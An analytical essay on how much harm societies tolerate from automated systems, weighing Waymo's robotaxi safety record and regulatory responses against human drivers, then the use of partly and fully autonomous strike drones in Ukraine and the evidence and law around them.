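When a robotaxi can't interpret something, it can contact a remote worker. Waymo says these workers give the car information, but the transport writer David Zipper says in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026) that they occasionally take the controls. Either way, the cars depend on them in unusual conditions. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymos froze and blocked major intersections. California's new rules set training and licensing standards for remote staff. They also require companies to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds, and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order.

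Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and until a 2025 amendment a car that scraped its underside on a kerb could count as a reportable crash. Human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported, so comparing the two crash records takes a lot of work.

### A death in Tempe, 2018

Uber came to test in Arizona partly because California was stricter. In December 2016 the company put self-driving cars on San Francisco's streets without a testing permit. California revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona, which required no such permit.

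On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents for the federal government, found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software kept changing the classification, from vehicle to bicycle to unknown object, and discarded its record of Herzberg's earlier movements each time, so it failed to predict the crossing. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, which left emergency braking to the safety driver, who was looking at a phone.

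An attentive safety driver could have avoided the crash, according to *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a legal study. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The NTSB also blamed Uber's weak safety procedures and Arizona's thin oversight.

Uber stopped testing everywhere, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state. The company resumed on a small scale in Pittsburgh that December and sold the division to a competitor, Aurora, two years later. The division was also expensive, so the death may not have been the only reason for the sale. Arizona stayed open to other companies, and in 2020 Waymo launched its driverless public service in Phoenix, which borders Tempe.

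This is the closest that public roads come to a place to test freely, and it went badly for Uber. Its engineers and other companies could learn from the crash, but Uber lost most of the time and public trust it needed to apply the lesson.

### A severe injury in San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw the victim into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company that was then Waymo's main competitor. The robotaxi braked hard but ended up on top of the pedestrian. It then pulled over, as Cruise had designed it to do after a collision, and dragged the victim about 20 feet.

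The victim survived and received a settlement of roughly $10 million. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and state regulators later fined the company after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about the dragging. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and GM closed the business in December 2024. GM blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding, but Cruise had spent the previous year trying to recover from the incident.

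A human driver caused the initial collision, and nobody died. If regulators had judged Cruise only on harm, they probably would not have stopped it over one severe injury, given how many people are badly hurt on San Francisco's streets. The concealment mattered because regulators rely on companies' own reports to know how their cars behave.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* suggests that Waymo may have made its cars more reluctant to move after a crash because of what happened to Cruise. It describes a November 2025 incident in Scottsdale, Arizona, in which a teenager climbed out of a moving Waymo, which braked but ran over the passenger's foot. The car stayed on the foot for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted it off.

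### Waymo's record to June 2026

According to Waymo's analysis, its driverless cars had 82% fewer injury crashes over 271.3 million miles to June 2026 than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77, or about 180 crashes instead of 1,020. They had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, roughly three instead of 58.

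The comparison takes several steps:

- Waymo's researchers take the company's crash reports to NHTSA and count every crash in which a driverless Waymo made contact and anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault.
- For the benchmark they use police-reported crashes and estimated mileage for human-driven passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways.
- They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile.
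- They raise the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates nobody reports to the police.

The last adjustment helps Waymo only slightly. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers depends on the type of crash. It had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected of human drivers, but 88 rear-end crashes, compared with 169. Understanding AI reviewed 78 serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 and found that in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. The few mistakes the review could attribute to Waymo were mostly excessive caution, such as stopping in a bad place. The review relied on Waymo's own accounts of the crashes.

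Researchers outside Waymo have reached similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, the cars had 68% fewer of these crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

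Insurance claims provide another check, because they don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The insurer Swiss Re led that study with Waymo's help, so it is less independent than the IIHS study.

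### What the critics dispute

Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that Waymo's cars carry no passengers for around half of their mileage in California. A taxi with one passenger half the time carries an average of 1.5 people, including the driver, while a robotaxi carries an average of 0.5. Koopman would therefore expect a third as much harm to a robotaxi's occupants even if it drove no better. Waymo replies that its count includes people outside its cars, and that crashes in which an airbag went off, which can happen with nobody aboard, also fell by 82%.

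Others object to the data. Henry Liu wants controlled experiments and doubts that a single record can cover several versions of the software. Koopman would reset the count after each major update. That would test the current version fairly, but it would leave too few miles to measure rare harm, and if the company updated often, it would never accumulate enough.

Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that a claim about the car's safety should include information about the remote workers who help it. Her objection applies more to claims about the software than to the crash rate, since passengers and pedestrians benefit from the whole system, including those workers. The objection would matter if the company expanded faster than it could hire remote workers.

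The counting rules can also leave out harm that a robotaxi helps to cause. In October 2025 a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways drove onto U.S. Route 101 by mistake and stopped in a lane. A car swerved round it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people complained of back pain. Waymo's comparison excludes the crash because it happened on a freeway, but it would not have counted on a city street either, because nothing touched the Waymo. Police data for human drivers also omit vehicles that nothing touched, so counting such cases only for Waymo would be unfair. But excluding them misses a kind of harm that a car prone to stopping may cause more often.

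The organisation Impact NYC claimed that Waymo has a higher rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths than New York's taxis and other for-hire cars. Miller (2026), who writes a transport newsletter, says the claim is wrong, and it is hard to reconcile with Waymo's own figures. Waymo reports three such crashes in 271 million miles, or about one every 90 million miles. American traffic averages about one death over the same distance. For the claim to be true, New York's taxis and for-hire cars would have to travel even further between crashes with a serious injury or death.

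The other robotaxi companies are harder to judge because, as IIHS points out, they do not publish their driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does not need mileage because it compares the mix of crash types for every company that reports to NHTSA with the mix for human drivers. This method can show that a smaller share of robotaxi crashes than of human drivers' crashes happens at intersections, but not whether any company crashes more often than people do.

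### What can be said about deaths

By June 2026, driverless Waymos had been involved in two fatal crashes. In January 2025 a car hit an empty Waymo in standing traffic in San Francisco, the first fatal crash to involve a driverless car, according to NBC Bay Area. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, and another vehicle then hit the motorcyclist. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a third crash, in August 2026, in which a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. None of the three Waymos was considered at fault, according to Westword.

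In January 2026 Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, calculated that Waymo averaged one fatal crash for every 64 million miles, worse than the roughly 80 million miles American drivers cover per death. By June the rate was one for every 136 million miles, better than the 2025 national average of about 91 million. After the Dallas crash it was probably one for every 100 million miles, or slightly fewer. The rate has changed too much in eight months to settle whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers.

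Waymo has had two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, which gives a 95% confidence interval for its true rate of about 0.09 to 2.7 per 100 million miles. The national death rate is 1.10, so Waymo's rate could be anywhere from about one-twelfth of the national rate to more than twice as high. The comparison is slightly unfair to Waymo, because the national rate counts a two-car crash that kills one person once, while a count by car would include it twice.

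Waymo has had three fatal crashes. It would have to reach about 700 million miles without another to show with 95% confidence that its fatal crash rate was below the national rate. At 4 million miles a week, that would take until about the middle of 2028, and average drivers would have four or five more deaths over that distance. Koopman suggests waiting for about 2 billion miles.

The much larger fall in serious injuries makes it likely that Waymo's cars also cause fewer deaths, since speeding, drunk driving and distraction cause many fatal crashes and the cars are not prone to them. Henry Liu cautions that robotaxi passengers may be less likely to wear seat belts, which would make the same collision more deadly.

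### The freeway ban of November 2026

On November 5, 2026, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280, and a video spread widely. On November 11, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all state freeways. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working.

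Nobody was hurt, and Waymo says there were no collisions. The company nevertheless paused freeway rides in its other markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars kept driving on ordinary streets.

Waymo then issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 cars in its fleet, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One was because cars had entered closed freeway lanes eight times between October 1 and November 6 and three more times on November 9. For now, Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways. The other was because cars failed to stay stopped when a police officer signalled by hand, and Waymo had no fix for this by the end of November.

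Human drivers kill about 100 Americans a day and are still allowed on freeways, so the freeway ban seems to hold driverless cars to a much stricter standard. But there are good reasons to treat a machine's error as a warning even when it hurts nobody. Eleven closed-lane incidents without an injury are weak evidence that such incidents are safe. By the same reasoning as for a surgeon's clean record, as many as one in four such incidents could still injure someone.

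A mistake by one human driver is also little evidence of how other people drive, whereas every Waymo runs similar software and may repeat the same mistake. Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June for driving past ramp closures and into construction zones in Arizona and California, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the DMV acted because the incursions continued despite corrective measures.

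The ban may still put some passengers in more danger, because those who would have taken a robotaxi on the freeway may now ride with a human driver. Nobody can say whether human drivers are more dangerous there, because Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways and the company says it has too few freeway miles for a freeway comparison.

California's regulators are therefore much less tolerant of error than of harm in general. Mines responded to similar near misses by changing their procedures and carrying on, which they could do because they control everyone on their roads. The DMV couldn't teach every construction crew and motorist how a Waymo behaves. It shrank the area where Waymo's cars may drive until the company can show that it has fixed the fault, whereas it had stopped Cruise altogether.

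### How safe people want the cars to be

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from self-driving cars or from human drivers. Respondents tolerated the two equally only when self-driving cars were four to five times as safe. About half hoped for a risk a hundred times lower than today's. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is between a fifth and a sixth of its human benchmark, so for injuries it would meet the four-to-five-times standard but not the hundredfold one.

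One reason for such demands is that most people think they drive better than average. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found in three studies with 4,566 participants that this belief, together with a general distrust of algorithms, made people reluctant to use self-driving cars unless they were extremely safe. Jonathan Slotkin makes a similar argument in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026), and says that the illusion is delaying machines that could save tens of thousands of lives a year. But it can't explain every objection, such as a pedestrian's objection to a robotaxi, which doesn't depend on how well the pedestrian drives.

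Survey answers are also a poor guide to what people do. A University of Southern California survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents in 2026 found that most doubted the safety of driverless taxis and only 5% had used one in the period it asked about, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). Yet by late 2025 Waymo was giving more than a million rides a month in California. Those passengers had chosen the risk, but people can react strongly to imposed risks even when the harm is small by the standards of traffic. When a Waymo killed Kitkat, a popular neighbourhood cat in San Francisco, in October 2025, people called for tighter regulation, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

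In January 2026 a Waymo hit a 9-year-old crossing a street in a school zone in Santa Monica, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph, faster than a person could have. But a careful driver might have been going more slowly outside a school at that hour, even if the average driver might not have been.

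British law sets a stricter standard than the average driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for driverless cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This excludes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers, who push up the average crash rate. When the government announced early pilots in 2025, it planned to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027, so there is no British record yet to test the standard.

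Nobody has good figures for how often careful drivers crash, because mileage data do not record who was sober and alert. Waymo gives this as a reason for comparing its cars with all drivers. Its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than average, so careful and competent drivers would be safer only if their injury crash rate were less than about a fifth of the average.

### Stricter and looser places

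California makes companies qualify separately for each stage of permission. Arizona relies mainly on a written statement that the cars can obey traffic law and stop safely if they fail. In 2017 Texas barred its cities from making their own rules, and it required no special state permit until a 2025 law introduced one for commercial driverless vehicles. If the pace depended on tolerance for harm, Arizona and Texas should have led, perhaps with more injuries.

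| Place | Public driverless service began | Waymo's miles to June 2026 | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, Arizona | 2020 | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area, California | 2022 | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles, California | 2023 | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin, Texas | 2024 | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |

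Phoenix came first, by two years, but both Californian cities started before Austin, and California now accounts for 55% of Waymo's driverless miles. Big cities with many potential paying riders seem to have mattered more than easy rules. Phoenix also has wide, dry streets, which make driverless driving easier regardless of the law.

The crash figures show no sign that states with looser rules had more injuries. Waymo's rate was lower in Phoenix and Austin than in either Californian city, and its improvement over human drivers varied as much within California as between states. IIHS found that Waymo crashed 4% more often than human drivers in Austin, but the sample was small and came from Waymo's first months there. It also found only a 35% reduction in San Francisco, the city where Waymo's own analysis shows the largest reduction. The two studies count different crashes, and Waymo's weighting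 towards busy districts may explain some of the gap, so the differences between cities are less certain than the overall result.

These figures can't show how loose rules affect a company less careful than Waymo. Waymo uses the same technology everywhere, and a company that has to satisfy California has little reason to build a worse car for Texas. Tesla also runs robotaxis in Austin, but it redacts the descriptions of its crashes and publishes no driverless mileage. If loose rules attract companies that could not meet stricter ones, records like Tesla's would not let outsiders measure the harm.

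Heavy lorries are a better example of rules holding back a technology. California kept driverless vehicles of more than 10,000 pounds off its roads until April 2026, partly because unions opposed them, according to FreightWaves' *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end*. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) reports that Aurora, which had bought Uber's self-driving division, welcomed the new rules. Aurora had already launched a driverless truck service in Texas in 2025, after years of tests there with safety drivers. Texas therefore moved ahead while California had an outright ban, as other states did with tractors that work among people, though its long, busy freight routes would have made it attractive anyway.

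Chinese cities have robotaxi fleets on a similar scale. Apollo Go, run by the technology company Baidu, announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles, when Waymo's total was at least 170 million. The Chinese government publishes no crash data, and Steven Shladover of the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors remove the public's posts about robotaxis that crash or break down. A failure in early April was too large to hide. Apollo Go's cars stopped across Wuhan, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have resulted. China's fleets grew quickly, but without crash records outsiders cannot tell whether its cities accepted more injuries or had few.

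## War: drones that choose and strike targets in Ukraine

Armies publish even less about their machines' failures than Chinese robotaxi companies do. Public evidence on autonomous drones in Ukraine comes mostly from interviews, wreckage and officials of countries at war, so it is weaker than the evidence on mining or American robotaxis. Most of it indicates that by late 2026 drones often steered themselves to targets that people had picked but rarely picked targets themselves.

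### Navigation, recognition, guidance and choice

A strike drone has to navigate, spot possible targets, choose one and hit it. Engineers have automated these tasks one at a time. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, which draws on more than a dozen interviews with developers, soldiers and analysts, reports that automation is increasingly common on the battlefield for every task except choosing the target.

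| Function | What the software does | Use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation without satellite signals | Compares the camera's view of the ground with stored images | In use, including on long flights into Russia |
| Target recognition | Marks likely targets in the video | Increasingly common as an aid to the pilot |
| Terminal guidance | Steers to a target the pilot has picked | Common on both sides |
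| Target choice | Picks what to strike without a person's approval | In tests, with a few reported uses in combat |

According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, drones in combat can now recognise a target from about 1 km away on average, up from 300 metres, and from 2 km in the best conditions.

Claims of full autonomy need care because Ukraine has no legal definition of the term, and CSIS found that people there often call any drone "autonomous" if it has some automatic steering. *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, calls the Hornet drones that hit Russian supply routes in June 2026 fully AI-powered. But it describes them as locking on to targets, which drones with terminal guidance also do.

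Weapons that select their own targets are much older than this war. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect and fire at an incoming missile without a further order once the crew has switched it to automatic. Israel's Harpy, a few decades old, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it. Both look for things that are rarely civilian, such as a fast object heading for the ship or a military radar signal. Such weapons have still made deadly mistakes. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries operating largely automatically shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three airmen. Identifying soldiers is harder for a drone, because a soldier on a blurred camera image can look much like a farmer.

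### Jamming, scarce pilots and cheap drones

When jamming cuts the pilot's link just short of the target, the drone will probably miss unless software can finish the flight. Fibre-optic cables avoid jamming but have other drawbacks.

Ukraine also has far fewer soldiers than Russia, and Euromaidan Press reports that a Russian drone unit called Rubicon prioritizes killing Ukrainian drone pilots. Better software would let pilots launch from further back, and might let one person run several strikes at once. It also shortens training. CSIS found that a soldier can learn to use a drone with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day.

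The Ukrainian military eventually wants to take its people out of direct combat. In December 2024 its forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and small drones but no infantry, though people steered the machines remotely.

Drones are also cheap enough to lose. Ukraine built nearly 2 million in 2024 and more than twice as many in 2025. Very few had much AI at first. In 2024, Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of that year's output. There appears to be no comparable public figure for 2026.

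CSIS reports that autonomous navigation, including over the last stretch to the target, raises a drone's success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. These estimates come from interviews with officials, soldiers and manufacturers, some of whom sell the software, not from a controlled trial. The paper also describes a three- to fourfold increase, although its ranges allow for anything from 3.5-fold to eightfold. Ukrainian forces count a strike within a "reasonable radius" as good enough, so the figures do not mean most drones hit an exact point.

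The cost of a hit is the drone's price divided by its hit rate. Suppose a plain drone costs $500 and hits 15% of the time, and guidance adds $300 and raises the rate to 75%. A hit then costs $1,067 instead of $3,333. Guidance would still lower the cost of a hit if it raised the rate to only 25%.

Letting the software choose the target as well would save much less money. Even if every drone then hit, the army would save money only if the extra equipment cost less than $267. The small Nvidia computers that investigators have found in Russian drones cost several hundred dollars each. Full autonomy is therefore worth its price only if it saves pilots' time or works where jamming prevents a pilot from finding any target.

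### The test near Chasiv Yar, 2024

In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told *New Scientist* about a test that Ukrainian forces had carried out two years earlier near the eastern towns of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* summarises his account. Ten quadcopters were programmed to fly 3 to 5 km in about ten minutes and then switch to "Terminator mode", in which the software looked for targets by itself. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said. The drones had no link to a pilot, so nobody could approve a strike or call one off.

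The drones sent back no video. People flew piloted drones over the area afterwards and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). If each hit took one drone, three of the ten found and hit something. That 30% is far below the 70–80% that CSIS gives for guided drones, though a guided drone usually flies at a target that somebody has already found.

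Kokhanovskyy's statements are the only evidence for these deaths, according to *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* from the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and probably won't, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). The Hungarian technology site PCWPlus reports in *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat* that Kokhanovskyy's present company took no part in the test, although he claims first-hand knowledge of it.

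Kokhanovskyy also had a reason to tell the story, because drone makers would gain from looser rules. Officials at the same event, which the Ukrainian embassy hosted, said the government was discussing such a change with defence companies. But Kokhanovskyy was describing something that Ukraine's rules forbid, which would be awkward to invent at an embassy event.

It may not have been the first attack of its kind. Reports from 2023 described Ukrainian drones finding and attacking vehicles, though not infantry, without human help. The Straits Times column also mentions a UN panel's finding that a Turkish drone attacked retreating fighters without a human decision.

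### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times reported in August that the drone had been choosing its own target. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), investigators think the operators sent the drone towards the petrol station, and software trained to recognise propane tanks was meant to select the exact target at the end of the flight. They believe the drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded there.

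The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) lists the main findings:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting radio signals.
- Investigators found Nvidia computers inside. One was unencrypted and held images of the terrain, along with code that, the experts said, showed which kinds of target the software could recognise and attack.

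The missing antennas and radio silence are good evidence that no pilot was steering. They do not show that software was choosing the target, because many pilotless missiles fly to coordinates fixed before launch. The evidence that software chose the target is the code, and outsiders have only the Ukrainian experts' account of what it did. Ukrainian officials showed the newspaper's reporters the wreckage of two other drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its products.

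Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system causing civilian deaths. She had written earlier of civilian casualties from Russia's V2U drone, so "first" may mean the first deaths that investigators could trace to a drone flying without an operator.

The steering seems to have failed, since the drone never reached the tanks. A remote pilot with a clear picture might have flown around the building. But if the drone had worked as intended, it would have blown up propane tanks at a petrol station in a city, which could have killed more people. Whoever launched it must have been prepared for civilians to die. Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in waves in Zaporizhzhia since May, and that some failed to explode.

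### Four kinds of tolerance

Armies accept several kinds of loss, and these have different effects on how quickly the technology improves.

Both armies accept almost any number of lost drones and missed targets, because a crash destroys a few hundred dollars of equipment and kills no trained crew. This tolerance speeds development, since units can test faulty new versions at the front. Each army mostly loses its own property, as a mine does when an empty truck slides into a bank of earth.

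The drones are meant to kill enemy soldiers, which the law of armed conflict allows unless the soldiers have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Armies differ on whether software may do this without a person's approval. Kokhanovskyy says the Terminator project has made no progress since the test because of existing restrictions. If he is right, a strict rule held back the last step to full autonomy, and this is the best support the war offers for the proving-ground view. But the test was not very effective, and poor results alone could have stalled the project.

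Tolerance for civilian deaths seems to have contributed least. It allows Russia to test drones over a city, among buildings and traffic, which Ukraine has less chance to do. Yet Russia is not clearly ahead. Ukraine has stricter rules and at least as much need, and by Kokhanovskyy's account it tried out software that chose human targets two years before the deaths in Zaporizhzhia. Kateryna Stepanenko, who studies Russia at the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine has an integrated battlefield data system that AI can learn from, and that Russia is behind. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) attributes Russia's progress to heavy investment in narrow military uses of AI, while it lags in general-purpose models.

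This is weak evidence, because there are only two armies to compare and both are secretive. It still counts against the idea that whichever army cares least about civilians will automatically have the best machines.

### Low exposure in a war zone

Some parts of the war resemble a mining site in that they have few bystanders. The Straits Times column describes a strip about 40 km wide between the two front lines, where drones spot and attack any person or vehicle that moves. Few civilians can live there. The test near Chasiv Yar depended on the belief that anyone the drones found would be an enemy.

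Interceptor drones, which hunt other drones, have begun to shoot down Russia's long-range Shahed attack drones autonomously, according to dev.ua. UNITED24 Media reports that interceptors succeed up to 95% of the time with AI assistance and account for nearly 30% of aerial kills, though it gives no source for these figures. Because there are few people in the sky, an interceptor that picks the wrong target will usually destroy another drone, and the main danger to people is falling debris.

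How often a drone hits the wrong vehicle depends heavily on where it is used. Suppose its software recognises 80% of enemy vehicles and mistakes 5% of all other vehicles for enemy ones. Where the two groups are equally common, one strike in 17 hits the wrong vehicle. In a town where other vehicles outnumber the enemy's by ten to one, five strikes in 13 do, with the same software. An army that wants to use it without accepting many more wrong strikes has to keep it where nearly everything is a legitimate target, roughly as the closed-site view would predict.

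### Why full autonomy stayed rare

The software still misses many targets. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press that, in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly overlooked targets that human pilots could see, including Russian tanks in open fields. A drone may also fail when snow changes how the ground looks or when the enemy disguises a target. After Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a 2025 drone attack on Russian airfields, Russian forces repainted aircraft and put tyres on them, which could confuse software that expects a clean outline.

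Manufacturers' figures can overstate how well their systems work. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works with Ukraine, said its software identifies Russian targets with more than 80% certainty, and showed a reporter images of vehicles with a percentage above each. Such percentages usually express the software's confidence rather than how often it is right. Measuring accuracy would require testing the software on vehicles whose identity is already known, in smoke and bad weather as well as in clear video.

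Soldiers also worry about friendly fire. Both armies use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, and troops from the two sides may be close together. A pilot who sees friendly markings can turn the drone away, but a drone without a link to a pilot will attack whatever its software has selected. Euromaidan Press found that many Ukrainians, and even some Russians, were wary of autonomous weapons for this reason.

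Commanders have other reasons to distrust autonomous drones. They remain legally responsible for the weapons they use, as Small Wars Journal points out, but a drone that flies without a link may leave no video or operator's log. They can't recall it if civilians or their own troops enter the area, and they may not know afterwards what it hit.

The lack of a link also makes it harder for engineers to see what went wrong and learn from it. A piloted drone sends back pictures almost until it explodes, whereas one without a link destroys the evidence along with itself. Ukraine had to send other drones to count the results of ten flights, and even then it could not tell what the software had detected and rejected. Full autonomy may therefore improve more slowly in combat than terminal guidance did.

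The law also matters, but accounts of Ukraine's rules differ. dev.ua describes a ban on using AI for the final stage of attacks on enemy personnel, while UNITED24 Media describes a broader rule that people must verify targets in the final stage. The narrower version fits better with Ukraine's wide use of terminal guidance. The rules do not seem to prevent every trial, since Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, said Ukraine was testing AI that selects targets by itself in Russian-occupied Crimea. No deaths from those tests have become public.

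International law only weakly restrains autonomous weapons. No treaty deals specifically with them, though states have discussed one for years. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that existing law requires attackers to verify their targets, but that prosecutors would struggle to punish a commander whose drone killed someone unforeseeably, because international criminal law requires intent. In Zaporizhzhia, the operators had chosen a type of target but no particular victim. The main restraint is therefore an army's own rules, which a government can change quickly.

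A rule that requires human approval does not guarantee much thought either. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the idea of a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument", because operators are pressured to defer to the speed and authority of the machine. This objection is serious where software suggests targets faster than people can check them, but it applies less to a drone pilot who has searched for a target and watched it on video before locking on.

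### The defence from survival

Defenders of Ukraine's use of these weapons argue that a country fighting for its existence can't be as scrupulous as one at peace. Russia has more soldiers, so every job a machine takes over may save Ukrainian lives, and a rule that made Ukraine lose the war would protect nobody. Hoskins accepts part of this despite doubts about human control, saying that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". Defenders can also argue that Russia will develop these weapons anyway, so Ukrainian restraint would not keep them off the battlefield.

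This is a strong argument for drones that need fewer pilots and resist jamming. It is a weaker argument for removing the person who chooses the target, since that depends on how much removing them would add. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, claimed in July 2026 that Ukraine's AI-guided drones had cut the average survival time of Russian recruits to 20–30 minutes, as Dubovyk reported in *CIA Director* (2026). The figure is hard to check, but if it is anywhere near the truth, Ukraine has achieved this while its rules still require a person to choose human targets.

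It also matters who is at risk. Ukrainian soldiers and voters arguably have some say in the risks their own army takes. Civilians in occupied Crimea, many of them Ukrainian citizens, have no say, although autonomous drones now search for targets around them. Russian soldiers are lawful targets until they surrender, but a soldier who tries to surrender has to make that clear to somebody. One captured Russian quoted by CSIS had seen only drones, and no Ukrainian soldiers, on the battlefield before surrendering. A pilot can notice raised hands and hold off, but software that attacks every person it finds would need a way to recognise surrender. Nothing in the accounts of the 2024 test suggests that those drones had one.

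Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told UNITED24 Media that clarity is needed about autonomous weapons. The argument that Ukraine needs these weapons to survive would be easier to judge if Ukraine stated which functions it needed, against which targets and where. An interceptor over open country and a drone that hunts people in an occupied town both help Ukraine survive, but they endanger very different people.

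The pressure may well overcome these distinctions. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, weapons technology expert McAuliffe (2026) thinks a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones is plausible within a few years, and worries that the incentives of war will push aside human judgement about proportionate force and harm to civilians.

### Armies at peace

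Armies that are not fighting for survival adopt autonomy more slowly and keep a person closer to the decision to strike. Western programmes mostly use AI to detect targets and navigate, and American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Small Wars Journal notes that the war with Iran also involved AI-assisted targeting, but under American practice a person still decided whether to attack. Being at war does not seem to be enough to make an army give up human approval of attacks.

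Their machines also take longer to develop. According to The Straits Times column, new versions of Ukrainian drones can appear within days. Anduril, an American defence company with a reputation for speed, took almost two years to get its Roadrunner interceptor from sketch to production, and its Australian arm spent three years on the Ghost Shark, an underwater drone. These machines are more complicated than a small quadcopter, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in pace.

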